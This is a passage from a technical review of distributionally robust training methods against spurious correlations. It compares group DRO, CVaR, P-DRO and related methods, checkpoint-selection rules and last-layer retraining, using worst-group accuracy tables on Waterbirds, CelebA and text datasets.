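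Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy over three seeds. They compared POTER with group DRO, JTT and two methods designed for noisy labels. KNN-RAD corrects labels by looking at an example's nearest neighbours and then retrains the last layer, and END oversamples examples chosen by the model's uncertainty. The column headings give the share of flipped labels:

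| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 15.1 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

Forming the groups from the flipped labels would explain group DRO's fall to about 50%, but the paper doesn't specify whether the experimenters did this. JTT did far worse than chance because it gives fixed extra weight to the first model's errors, which are mostly mislabelled majority examples when labels are noisy. The JTT and END figures come from END's original paper, so they are less directly comparable with the others.

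POTER's advantage was even larger when only the minority groups had wrong labels. With 60% of the minority groups' labels flipped, POTER scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and KNN-RAD scored 7.5%. KNN-RAD relies on neighbours to correct labels, and most of those neighbours were also mislabelled.

The reference set can be small, as accuracy on the original Waterbirds labels was still 89.8% with about 60 images instead of 599. Correct reference labels matter more, since flipping 30% of them lowered accuracy to 82.5%. Weighting examples by their distance to the nearest reference images gave only 76.7%. That rule lets any number of training images gain weight from the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport makes them share a limited amount of reference probability.

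Jo and colleagues used a different reference set for random noise, with equal numbers of typical and minority examples in each class. A practitioner would need to know the type of noise to choose between the reference sets. The paper gives no guarantee for the trained classifier and does not establish what happens when a group is missing from the reference set.

On CivilComments with 30% noise, POTER (63.1%) did about as well as KNN-RAD (62.9%) and AFR (63.3%), while group DRO fell to 50.1%. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. Jo and colleagues attribute its result to tuning that chose nearly uniform weights, so that the losses had little influence, and to its balancing of toxic and non-toxic comments.

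## How much depends on the way the final model is chosen?

A comparison between training objectives can depend on tuning, as AFR's result on CivilComments did. One training run produces many candidate models, because experimenters save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at regular intervals and can keep any of them. On Waterbirds, Michel and colleagues tested the classifier every 100 steps for 75 epochs, which gives about 112 checkpoints. They tried four radii for the KL ball, which gives about 450 candidates for each random seed.

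The final model is usually the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. On BiasedSST, this rule favours a classifier that uses only the prefix, which averages about 95%, over the group DRO models, which averaged 77.9%. If a run contains both kinds of checkpoint, the rule selects the prefix-only one, which performs poorly on the minority group.

Group-labelled validation selects the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. This is the right quantity to select on, but measuring it requires the group labels that CVaR, the KL ball and parametric adversaries are supposed to do without.

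### The Minmax rule

In 2021, Michel and colleagues proposed a rule for P-DRO that needs no group labels. Each P-DRO checkpoint consists of a classifier and the adversary that was training against it. Their rule, Minmax, tests every classifier against all the saved adversaries:

1. Reject any adversary whose KL divergence on the validation data is above log 10.
2. Compute each classifier's weighted validation loss under every remaining adversary, including the initial one, which weights all examples equally.
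3. Score each classifier by the highest of these losses.
4. Keep the classifier with the lowest score.

In symbols, the chosen classifier is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta_i} \; \max_{j} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} w_j(x,y)\, \ell(x,y;\theta_i)$$

where D is the validation set and w_j is the weight that adversary j gives an example.

Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the examples. One classifier gets all of that group wrong and everything else right, while another is wrong on 10% of every group. The first has the higher average accuracy, 95% against 90%. But their weighted error rates are 50% and 10% under an adversary that puts half its weight on the minority. Minmax based on error rates would then keep the second classifier, unless another saved adversary had concentrated on its mistakes.

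An exact version would train a new adversary against each classifier, which would take a lot of computation. Michel and colleagues also save memory with a greedy version that keeps only the best classifier so far and compares it with each new one. This version needs the old adversaries' weights on the validation examples but not the adversaries themselves. To choose between two settings, such as two learning rates, they pool the adversaries from both runs.

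With a threshold of log 10, an adversary can spread all its weight evenly over any subset that makes up at least 10% of the validation data. Each minority group in BiasedSST makes up only about 2.5%, but by calculation the adversary can still put about 77% of its weight on one of them. Thresholds between log 5 and log 20 all worked in the 2021 tests, although the choice mattered more for adversaries with a high learning rate.

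Michel and colleagues also used Minmax for the KL ball, with weights computed from the losses. With exact weights and a single radius, each classifier's own adversary gives it the highest loss possible within the ball, so Minmax picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over the KL ball on the validation data. This rule uses only the losses, so in the earlier case B it would choose the shortcut model, just as training would.

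### How much accuracy does the stopping rule decide?

Michel and colleagues tested the rules on P-DRO runs on BiasedSST, using the same hyperparameters throughout. These are the worst-group accuracies on the validation data:

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Minmax without the threshold | 25.2 ± 13.0 |
| Minmax with the threshold | 31.3 ± 10.1 |
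| Greedy Minmax with the threshold | 32.2 ± 11.2 |
| Group-labelled validation | 51.0 ± 5.0 |

When the final model was chosen by average accuracy, robust training did not help the worst group. The differences between the three versions of Minmax are well within the noise, so this test doesn't show whether the threshold helps.

The gap between Minmax and group labels is probably smaller than it looks. Group-labelled validation picks the checkpoint with the highest score on the validation data, and the table reports that same score, so luck inflates it. The groups are also tiny, which makes the scores noisy. The three Minmax averages are all whole multiples of 100/115, as they would be if the worst group had 23 reviews in each of five runs. One review would then change a run's accuracy by more than 4 points.

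The text of the 2021 paper gives k = 5 for this test, where k is the number of recent minibatches that P-DRO uses to estimate its normaliser Z, but the last two rows match the results listed elsewhere for k = 10. At k = 5, greedy Minmax reached 44.7% and group-labelled validation reached 50.4%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 19. The gap ranges from 6 to 19 points across all seven settings in that list, so how much worse the results are without group labels depends heavily on the adversary's hyperparameters.

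The choice of hyperparameters mattered less than the choice of checkpoint. Across the seven settings, picking by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.0%, picking by Minmax with the threshold gave 35.7%, and picking by group labels gave 38.3%, with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because one of the seven settings reached 44.7% by itself and a rule that picks the best setting should have scored at least that.

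### Toxic tweets with and without group labels

Selection can change the ranking of the objectives, as results on two collections of tweets, DWMW17 and FDCL18, show. In 2021, Michel and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on DWMW17 and BERT on FDCL18, choosing models first without group labels and then with group-labelled validation. In 2022, they added CVaR, χ²-DRO and RP-DRO on FDCL18, without group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracies over five runs. Group DRO appears only in the group-labelled columns because it always used group labels.

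| Method | DWMW17, no group labels | DWMW17, group-labelled validation | FDCL18, no group labels | FDCL18, group-labelled validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2 ± 1.7 | 53.2 ± 0.9 | 19.6 ± 7.0 | 34.1 ± 3.2 |
| Topic DRO | 45.3 ± 3.5 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 16.5 ± 5.5 | 34.8 ± 3.7 |
| CVaR | – | – | 11.2 ± 7.6 | – |
| χ²-DRO | – | – | 15.7 ± 2.6 | – |
| KL ball | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 49.4 ± 5.6 | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 43.1 ± 7.0 |
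| P-DRO | 69.1 ± 1.7 | 63.1 ± 4.3 | 30.3 ± 10.1 | 47.6 ± 4.5 |
| RP-DRO | – | – | 53.5 ± 1.7 | – |
| Group DRO | – | 74.5 ± 1.7 | – | 55.2 ± 4.0 |

On FDCL18, the KL ball's worst-group accuracy is 2 points below ERM's when the final model is chosen without group labels. Choosing it with group labels raises that accuracy by 26 points and puts the KL ball 9 points ahead of ERM, or about 2.6 standard errors. Training had therefore produced models that did much better on the worst group than the one the label-free rule chose. Choosing with group labels also lowered the KL ball's average accuracy from 81.2% to 69.5%, while ERM's fell only from 81.6% to 78.8%.

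ERM did at least as well on the worst group when its checkpoint was chosen with group labels (34.1% accuracy) as P-DRO did when its checkpoint was chosen without them (30.3%). If only the robust method's checkpoint were chosen with group labels, the resulting gain would be attributed to its objective, even though ERM could have had part of that gain from the same selection method.

RP-DRO is the exception, because it did well without group labels. Its 53.5% is within the noise of group DRO's 55.2%, and its average accuracy was higher (76.6% compared with 72.4%). CVaR did worst on both measures, with an average of 69.2%.

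On DWMW17, choosing the model with group-labelled validation data made two methods worse. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 5 points for the KL ball, which could be chance, and by 6 points for P-DRO, which is about 2.9 standard errors. Average accuracy also fell, by 12 and 7 points respectively. Small validation groups are a likely reason. Only 6% of the 25,000 tweets are hate speech, so a validation set with a tenth of the data would have about 150 such tweets across four dialects. A few lucky predictions in the smallest group could then determine which checkpoint is chosen. Michel and colleagues merged groups with fewer than 100 examples in the test set, but they don't describe doing so for validation.

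Group DRO's result on DWMW17 also needs caution. Its worst-group accuracy (74.5%) is higher than its average accuracy (65.8%). An average over groups cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different tweets.

### Two scores for ERM on BiasedSST

In the 2022 paper, ERM's worst-group score is 2.2% in the main comparison and 33.0% in the batch-size experiment. The corresponding average accuracies are 95.1% and 92.4%, which suggests that the two experiments used different selection rules. Selecting for the highest average accuracy would not have produced a 92.4% checkpoint if the same run contained one near 95%.

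In the main comparison, the ERM model was selected without group labels. Michel and colleagues don't name the criterion, but it was probably average accuracy, which they described in 2021 as the baseline stopping rule. A score of 2.2% is also what we would expect if the rule favoured classifiers that rely on the prefix.

No published description settles which selection rule produced the 33.0%. Michel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), includes the same batch-size table, also without a selection rule. The most likely candidate is group-labelled validation, which Michel and colleagues used in the label-noise experiment in the same part of the paper. For that experiment, the thesis reports an average accuracy of 88.0% for RP-DRO before any noise was added, close to the 88.3% in the batch-size table for the same temperature and the standard batch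 size. This suggests that both experiments used the same rule, but another rule could also produce similar averages.

If this reading is right, RP-DRO led ERM by 49 points when neither used group labels and by 11 points when both used them to choose the final model. Much of the 49-point lead would then come from discarding ERM's better checkpoints.

### Why does CVaR beat ERM in one CelebA experiment and lose in another?

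In the DORO experiments, CVaR beat ERM on CelebA's worst group by 66.4% to 53.9%. In the 2022 comparison it lost by 36.0% to 40.3%, although that deficit could be chance. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | DORO experiments | 2022 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of final model | Group-labelled validation | No group labels, except for group DRO |
| Network | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
| Groups in the score | 16, overlapping | 4 |
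| Batch size | 400 | 32 |
| Training length | 30 epochs | 13 epochs |
| α for CVaR | 0.1, the best of a search | Not given |

The number of groups can't explain why both methods scored higher in the DORO experiments. The 16 groups include all four groups of the 2022 comparison, so the additional ones couldn't raise the worst score.

Selection is a strong suspect. Zhai and colleagues tested several selection rules on CelebA, with α = 0.2 for all the robust objectives. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

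| Training | Group-labelled validation | Highest average accuracy | Lowest validation CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% |

When the final model was chosen without group labels, none of the robust objectives beat ERM. CVaR-DORO lost its 18-point lead over ERM, and χ²-DRO went from 9 points above ERM to 25 below. The model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss, and choosing by validation CVaR did not help the models trained with CVaR, even though it matches their training objective.

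The table also shows that CVaR at α = 0.2 was 4 points below ERM even with group-labelled validation, so selection isn't the whole explanation. CVaR's win in the main DORO experiments also depended on using α = 0.1. Nobody has rerun either experiment changing one difference at a time, and the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

### Can a better rule replace group labels?

Zhai and colleagues argue that no selection rule without group information can be guaranteed to beat choosing by average accuracy. If a rule picks a model that makes more errors than the most accurate one, someone could define a group from examples that the chosen model gets wrong and the most accurate one gets right. The chosen model's worst-group accuracy would then be zero. Because of the earlier theorem about CVaR and counting errors, choosing by accuracy on the worst fraction α of examples doesn't avoid this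 problem. A useful rule therefore has to assume something about what the neglected groups look like.

Minmax selection works if the saved adversaries have concentrated on the groups that matter. The rule in *Change is Hard*, which picks the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, works if the neglected group belongs to a class that the model classifies poorly.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) introduces EVaLS, a method that divides the validation data into inferred "environments" and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on its worst environment. The paper presents experimental evidence that this can replace group labels in model selection, as long as the environments differ in their mix of groups.

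In the Minmax example, one classifier is wrong on the whole minority and the other is wrong on 10% of every group. If the minority makes up 2% of one environment and 20% of another, the classifiers' worst-environment accuracies are 80% and 90%, so the rule selects the second. If the minority makes up 5% of each environment, the accuracies are 95% and 90%, so the rule selects the first, which relies on the shortcut. Topic DRO had the same weakness on BiasedSST.

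## What happens to group DRO when the groups are wrong or incomplete?

Most of the experiments so far tested group DRO on the same groups it was trained on. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so it depends on that match.

Group DRO protects against test distributions that are mixtures of the training groups. The test distribution can fall outside these mixtures if the groups do not isolate the spurious feature, or if the examples within a group change between training and test. Even when the groups are right, the group with the highest loss may be too small or noisy to learn from. Group DRO also needs group labels, so if the data lacks them, they must be obtained or inferred before training.

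### Groups that do not isolate the spurious feature

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, constructed a case in which no choice of group weights removes the spurious correlation. The label Y and the spurious feature S are both either 0 or 1. In the first group, half the examples with S = 0 have label 1, as do all those with S = 1. In the second group, none of the examples with S = 0 have label 1, and half of those with S = 1 do. Suppose S is evenly split in both groups and the adversary gives the first group a share w of the weight. Then

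$$P(Y=1 \mid S=0) = \frac{w}{2}, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid S=1) = \frac{1+w}{2}$$

The difference is ½ for every w. Moving weight to the second group weakens the link between S = 1 and label 1 but strengthens the link between S = 0 and label 0 by the same amount.

Zhou and colleagues built the same conflict into CelebA by dividing the training images into two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
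| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

Every man in group 1 and every woman in group 2 has dark hair. The adversary can give blond men more weight only by choosing group 2, where they make up 2.7% of the images.

For MultiNLI, they split the negation words into two sets and mixed the groups in a similar way. For the tweets in FDCL18, they grouped by dialect alone and ignored the label. These are the accuracies on the worst of the true groups, in per cent, over five runs:

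| Data set | ERM | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, altered groups | GC-DRO, altered groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 ± 1.0 | 86.1 ± 2.0 | 42.9 ± 0.9 | 82.9 ± 1.5 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 ± 2.5 | 77.9 ± 1.4 | 69.7 ± 2.0 | 75.3 ± 0.9 |
| FDCL18 | 34.3 ± 1.8 | 56.0 ± 1.7 | 35.2 ± 2.2 | 48.4 ± 6.7 |

With the altered groups, group DRO performed about as well as ERM. Its largest lead was under 3 points, on CelebA. The first two partitions are artificial, since Zhou and colleagues designed them to make group DRO fail. But a practitioner might well group tweets by dialect, and doing so removed nearly all of group DRO's 22-point lead. Clustering the tweets automatically to form groups did not help either.

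GC-DRO (group-conditional DRO) is their remedy. Its adversary can reweight the examples inside each group as well as the groups themselves. It raises the weight of the highest-loss examples in every group, but of a smaller fraction in larger groups. If group i has nᵢ of the N training examples, that fraction is about

$$\frac{\beta (N - n_i)}{N - \beta n_i}$$

where 1/β limits how far an example's weight within its group can rise. At β = 0.1, the value used for CelebA, this gives about 3,600 images in group 2, enough to include all 1,387 blond men.

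GC-DRO applies something like CVaR inside each group, and it lost average accuracy, as CVaR often does. On CelebA's altered groups, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 95.8% for group DRO. GC-DRO also needed correct group labels for the validation data, because Zhou and colleagues chose the final models by accuracy on the true groups.

Plain CVaR doesn't use the groups, so a bad partition can't hurt it. When Liu and colleagues tuned it with group-labelled validation, it scored 64.4% on CelebA's worst group, well above group DRO's 42.9% here. Its average accuracy was only 82.5%, and GC-DRO did better on both measures. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks. Zhou and colleagues did not test CVaR over single examples.

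### Which groupings can undo the bias?

A practitioner who doesn't know the spurious feature may group the data by whichever attribute shows a gap in accuracy. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not close the gap. The model had learned to use chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex's images.

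Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four data sets. In their X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs, the spurious feature is a pacemaker and the second attribute is sex. The pacemaker predicts the label correctly for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of label, pacemaker and sex are equally common.

For each grouping, they calculated how close the best group weights could bring the training data to this balanced distribution. The table gives that minimum divergence for group DRO. The accuracies are for the worse-served value of the second attribute, averaged over group DRO and resampling, a method that draws every group equally often:

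| Groups based on | Minimum divergence | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% ± 2.5 |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4% ± 2.4 |
| Second attribute and label | 0.527 | 69.9% ± 1.6 |
| Random assignment | 0.527 | 69.3% ± 2.0 |
| Spurious feature and label | 0.113 | 77.9% ± 2.0 |
| The same, with 50% noise in the group labels | 0.118 | 74.1% ± 1.6 |
| All three | 0 | 79.2% ± 1.3 |

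Grouping by the spurious feature and the label reduced the gap between the sexes, and the equivalent gaps in the other data sets, more than grouping by the second attribute did. The best groups for training can therefore differ from the groups between which the gap is measured.

Grouping by the second attribute did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 combinations of data set and method. In the table, though, it did about as well as random grouping, and neither differed from ERM by more than the noise. Any harm may therefore come from the training methods themselves. Splitting useful groups further made little difference, so a practitioner who is unsure which attribute matters could include several.

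The minimum divergence predicted test performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. But nearly every grouping has a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.11, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between groupings that isolate the spurious feature and those that don't. The measure also does not fully capture the effect of noisy group labels. When more than 10% of the labels were wrong, group DRO's performance fell, but its minimum divergence hardly changed. The minimum is calculated with the weights that bring the data closest to the balanced distribution, whereas the adversary chooses the weights that give the highest loss.

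The published figures also match the divergence taken in the opposite direction from the paper's formula. The formula as written would give 0.34 for the first value and about 0.10 for the spurious feature and label, which leaves the main ranking unchanged.

The published direction is the one that defines the KL ball, so a KL adversary with a radius of at least 0.527 could choose the balanced distribution without any group labels. CVaR could do so at α = 0.1 or below, because the rarest combinations need ten times their original weight. These adversaries could instead put the extra weight on mislabelled examples. By the earlier calculation for noisy labels, the best response to the KL adversary would be a classifier that learns nothing once about 10% of the labels were wrong. For CVaR, this would happen once 5% were wrong.

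### When the examples inside a group change

Even the right groups protect only against changes in their proportions. In their work on hierarchical ambiguity sets, Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the minority group itself looks different in use. They altered three data sets:

- In Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees.
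- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing.
- In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing.

Their method lets each group's own distribution shift to guard against such changes. In practice, it minimises

$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[ \max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y) \right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

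Here z(x) is the network's internal representation of image x, and z′ is a nearby point. At each step, training moves the representation in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has moved farther than the radius ε_g, and then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO. In Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land.

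These are the worst-group accuracies over three runs:

| Data set | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, altered | Hierarchical, original | Hierarchical, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 73.6 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |
| Waterbirds (corrected labels) | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

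Group DRO lost nearly 30 points on CelebA. The hierarchical method recovered 12 of them but still did much worse than on the original data. Three other methods that use group labels scored between 50% and 61% on the altered version. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the altered test group is small. The choice of photographs therefore adds uncertainty that the spread between runs does not include. On Colored MNIST, the hierarchical method's gain over group DRO is within the noise.

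On Waterbirds, the damage from changing waterfowl to seabirds appears only after the labels are corrected. The original data set labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and group DRO scored 90.6% on it, less than on the altered version. Correcting those labels raised the score on the original split to 94.1%, a larger gain than the loss that change then caused.

CVaR and the KL ball could not have covered the CelebA shift, because no reweighting can add glasses to a training set in which no blond man wears them. They could cover a milder version in which, say, 70 of the 1,387 blond men in training wore glasses. Group DRO would still give all 1,387 the same weight, while CVaR could put all its weight on the 70 if α were at most 0.0004, and the KL ball could do the same with a radius of about 7.8. But with α that small, CVaR would train on only the highest-loss image in any ordinary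 minibatch, whether or not it showed a blond man with glasses.

Another extension enlarges the worst case in a different way. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2025 conference paper, give each of m groups its own output layer, or expert, on top of a shared network. If R_ij is the average loss of expert i on group j, their method (MEDRO) minimises

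$$\sum_{i} R_{ii} + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij}$$

The first term keeps each expert accurate on its own group, and the second penalises the worst of the m² pairings. With four groups, there are 16 pairings instead of four group losses. Because the group of a new example is unknown, the model averages the experts' outputs to make a prediction.

Over five runs, worst-group accuracy rose from group DRO's 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, though the Waterbirds gain could be due to chance. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CelebA and 1.9 points on Waterbirds. Both group DRO baselines are below those that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, which were 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds.

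Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set, but every R_ij still uses training data from group j. The additional worst cases pair an expert with a group it fits poorly, and they contain no new kinds of examples. The objective therefore would not directly protect against errors on blond men with glasses or reliance on a spurious feature that the groups fail to isolate.

### When the worst group is a poor guide

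The group with the highest loss may not be the most useful one to train on. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) shows this with linear classifiers in three settings, each with three groups.

In one experiment, two groups had 450 examples each and a third had 100. The experimenters flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. That group's loss stayed the highest, so group DRO trained on it alone and ignored the 550 correctly labelled examples in the other two groups.

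In the case with a tiny group, the three groups have 499, 499 and 2 examples, and the best boundary between the classes turns by 30 degrees from each group to the next. The middle group's boundary is the best compromise. Group DRO targeted it by putting half its weight on the first group and half on the third, so the third group's two examples carried half the weight.

In one case, a spurious feature equals the label in a group of 490 examples, equals the opposite label in a group of 20, and is only weakly related to the label in another group of 490. Group DRO balanced the first two groups against each other, which cancels the feature's correlation with the label. It could instead have trained on the third group, which has plenty of examples and in which the feature barely helps predict the label.

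Such weights reduce the effective sample size, 1/Σqᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise. For 1,000 examples, it is about 8 in the setting with the tiny group and about 77 in the last setting.

Piratla and colleagues' alternative, common gradient descent (CGD), gives more weight to a group if a training step on it would also reduce the losses of the others. It therefore favoured the middle group in the second setting and the group with the nearly useless feature in the third. These are the highest group losses on test data, averaged over six runs:

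| Setting | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy group | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Tiny group | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Small opposing group | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |

In the last two settings, group DRO did no better on the worst group than a classifier that always gives both labels a probability of one half, which has a loss of 0.69. However, CGD gives up the worst-case guarantee, as Piratla and colleagues prove only that it reaches a stationary point of the average loss over groups. With neural networks, CGD beat group DRO by about 4 points on the worst group of both Waterbirds and CelebA and matched it on MultiNLI.

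They also report that group DRO did worse than ERM in four of five tests from *WILDS*. In the fifth, CivilComments, group DRO beat ERM by 14 points. Each of the four deficits is less than two standard errors, so any one of them could be due to chance. Three of those four tests use new domains, such as other hospitals, which may not be mixtures of the training groups. These results give little reason to expect a gain on new domains, but they don't establish that group DRO does harm.

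A loss-only objective would have done worse in the noisy setting. The flipped labels are 9% of the training data, so by the earlier calculation CVaR would learn nothing at any α below 0.18. In the setting with the tiny group, CVaR at α = 0.1 could give the two examples at most 2% of the weight. This cap avoids relying on them but leaves their group almost unprotected.

### Inferring the groups

When the training data have no group labels, a second model can supply them. PG-DRO, which Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, introduced, trains a classifier for the spurious feature on a small labelled sample and keeps its uncertainty. If that classifier gives a waterbird's background a 70% chance of being land, the image counts as 0.7 of an example in one group and 0.3 in the other. With Q_ig as the probability that example i belongs to group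 g, the loss of a group becomes

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i Q_{ig} \, \ell_i}{\sum_i Q_{ig}}$$

Training then minimises the largest of these losses, with the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues used.

On CelebA, PG-DRO scored 89.4% on the worst group with group labels for 5% of the validation data, or 988 photographs. Group DRO scored 88.7% ± 1.5 with labels for all 182,637 training and validation photographs. The 0.7-point difference is within the noise, so PG-DRO matched group DRO with far fewer labels. It needs so few because the second model only has to recognise gender, which it can learn from all 988 photographs, even though only about nine of them show blond men. CVaR tuned with all the validation labels scored only 64.4%.

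Keeping the uncertainty about group membership gave a small but consistent advantage. With the same 5% of labels, group DRO on the most likely groups scored 87.5% on CelebA. Across ten comparisons on CelebA and Waterbirds, PG-DRO scored 1 to 3 points higher in nine and tied in one. Two of the comparisons used a method that needs no group labels from the data set, and PG-DRO still reached 88.8% on CelebA and 89.4% on Waterbirds.

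Other methods infer the groups from how an ordinary ERM model learns. They need a stage at which the model has learned the spurious feature but little of the core feature. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested this with two versions of an image data set called SpuCoSun, which has four classes and 16 groups. ERM learns the spurious feature early in one version and later in the other, though still before the core feature. The table compares three such methods (JTT, SPARE and EIIL) with SSA, which infers groups from labelled validation data, and with simple balancing of the true groups:

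| Method | Worst group, learned early | Worst group, learned late |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 ± 3.5 | 29.3 ± 1.4 |
| JTT | 63.5 ± 0.3 | 55.8 ± 1.1 |
| SPARE | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 62.2 ± 1.4 |
| EIIL | 64.4 ± 3.2 | 65.9 ± 1.3 |
| SSA | 66.0 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.8 |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that inferring groups is harder when the model learns the spurious feature late. JTT and SPARE were less accurate in that case, but EIIL was not. The gap between each method and balancing the true groups is better evidence for the conclusion. When the model learned the feature early, all three methods came within a point of balancing the true groups or beat it. When it learned the feature late, they fell short by 14, 8 and 4 points. SSA stayed within about a point of the true groups, probably because its labelled examples identify the spurious feature directly.

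## Do the results hold for pretrained models and language models?

Most networks in the earlier experiments were pretrained. Before training on the biased data, ResNet50 had learned to classify more than a million photographs, and BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia. Such a network may already represent both a bird and its background. Training against a worst case could then improve these representations, or it could change only how the last layer uses them.

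### Replacing only the last layer

The earlier layers of ResNet50 turn an image into 2,048 numbers, its features, and the last layer adds these up with a separate set of weights for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how much the last layer matters with a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

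1. Train the whole network with ERM on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Draw the same number of validation examples from every group.
4. Train a new last layer on their features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times and average the weights.

The smallest validation group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so each new last layer learns from only 532. These are the worst-group test accuracies in per cent:

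| Data set | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 69.9 |

DFR achieved about three quarters of group DRO's gain on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on the other data sets. The group DRO figures match the ones Liu and colleagues published without standard deviations, so differences of a point or two mean little. DFR also needs fewer group labels. On Waterbirds, it uses labels for the 1,199 validation images, while group DRO also needs labels for the 4,795 training images.

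Another test shows why such a small change can be enough. Networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. For a network that had seen no minority images in training, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

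*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether group DRO learns better features than ERM by training a new last layer for both kinds of network. On Waterbirds, the new layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across the image and text data sets tested, no method that balanced or reweighted the groups beat ERM by more than one or two points once the last layer was replaced. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from a better last layer.

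The same seems true of regularisation. On CelebA, training without an ℓ2 penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was replaced and the highest afterwards. So a network that fits all its training data can still hold the information it needs to classify the minority. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training the new last layer on the original training data worked less well than using held-out examples.

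When the features are frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier with a convex loss. The convergence guarantee for group DRO and Levy and colleagues' experiments with CVaR on linear classifiers therefore apply much more directly to training this layer than to training a whole network. But Izmailov and colleagues did not test CVaR or a KL ball, so whether those objectives change the features is still an open question.

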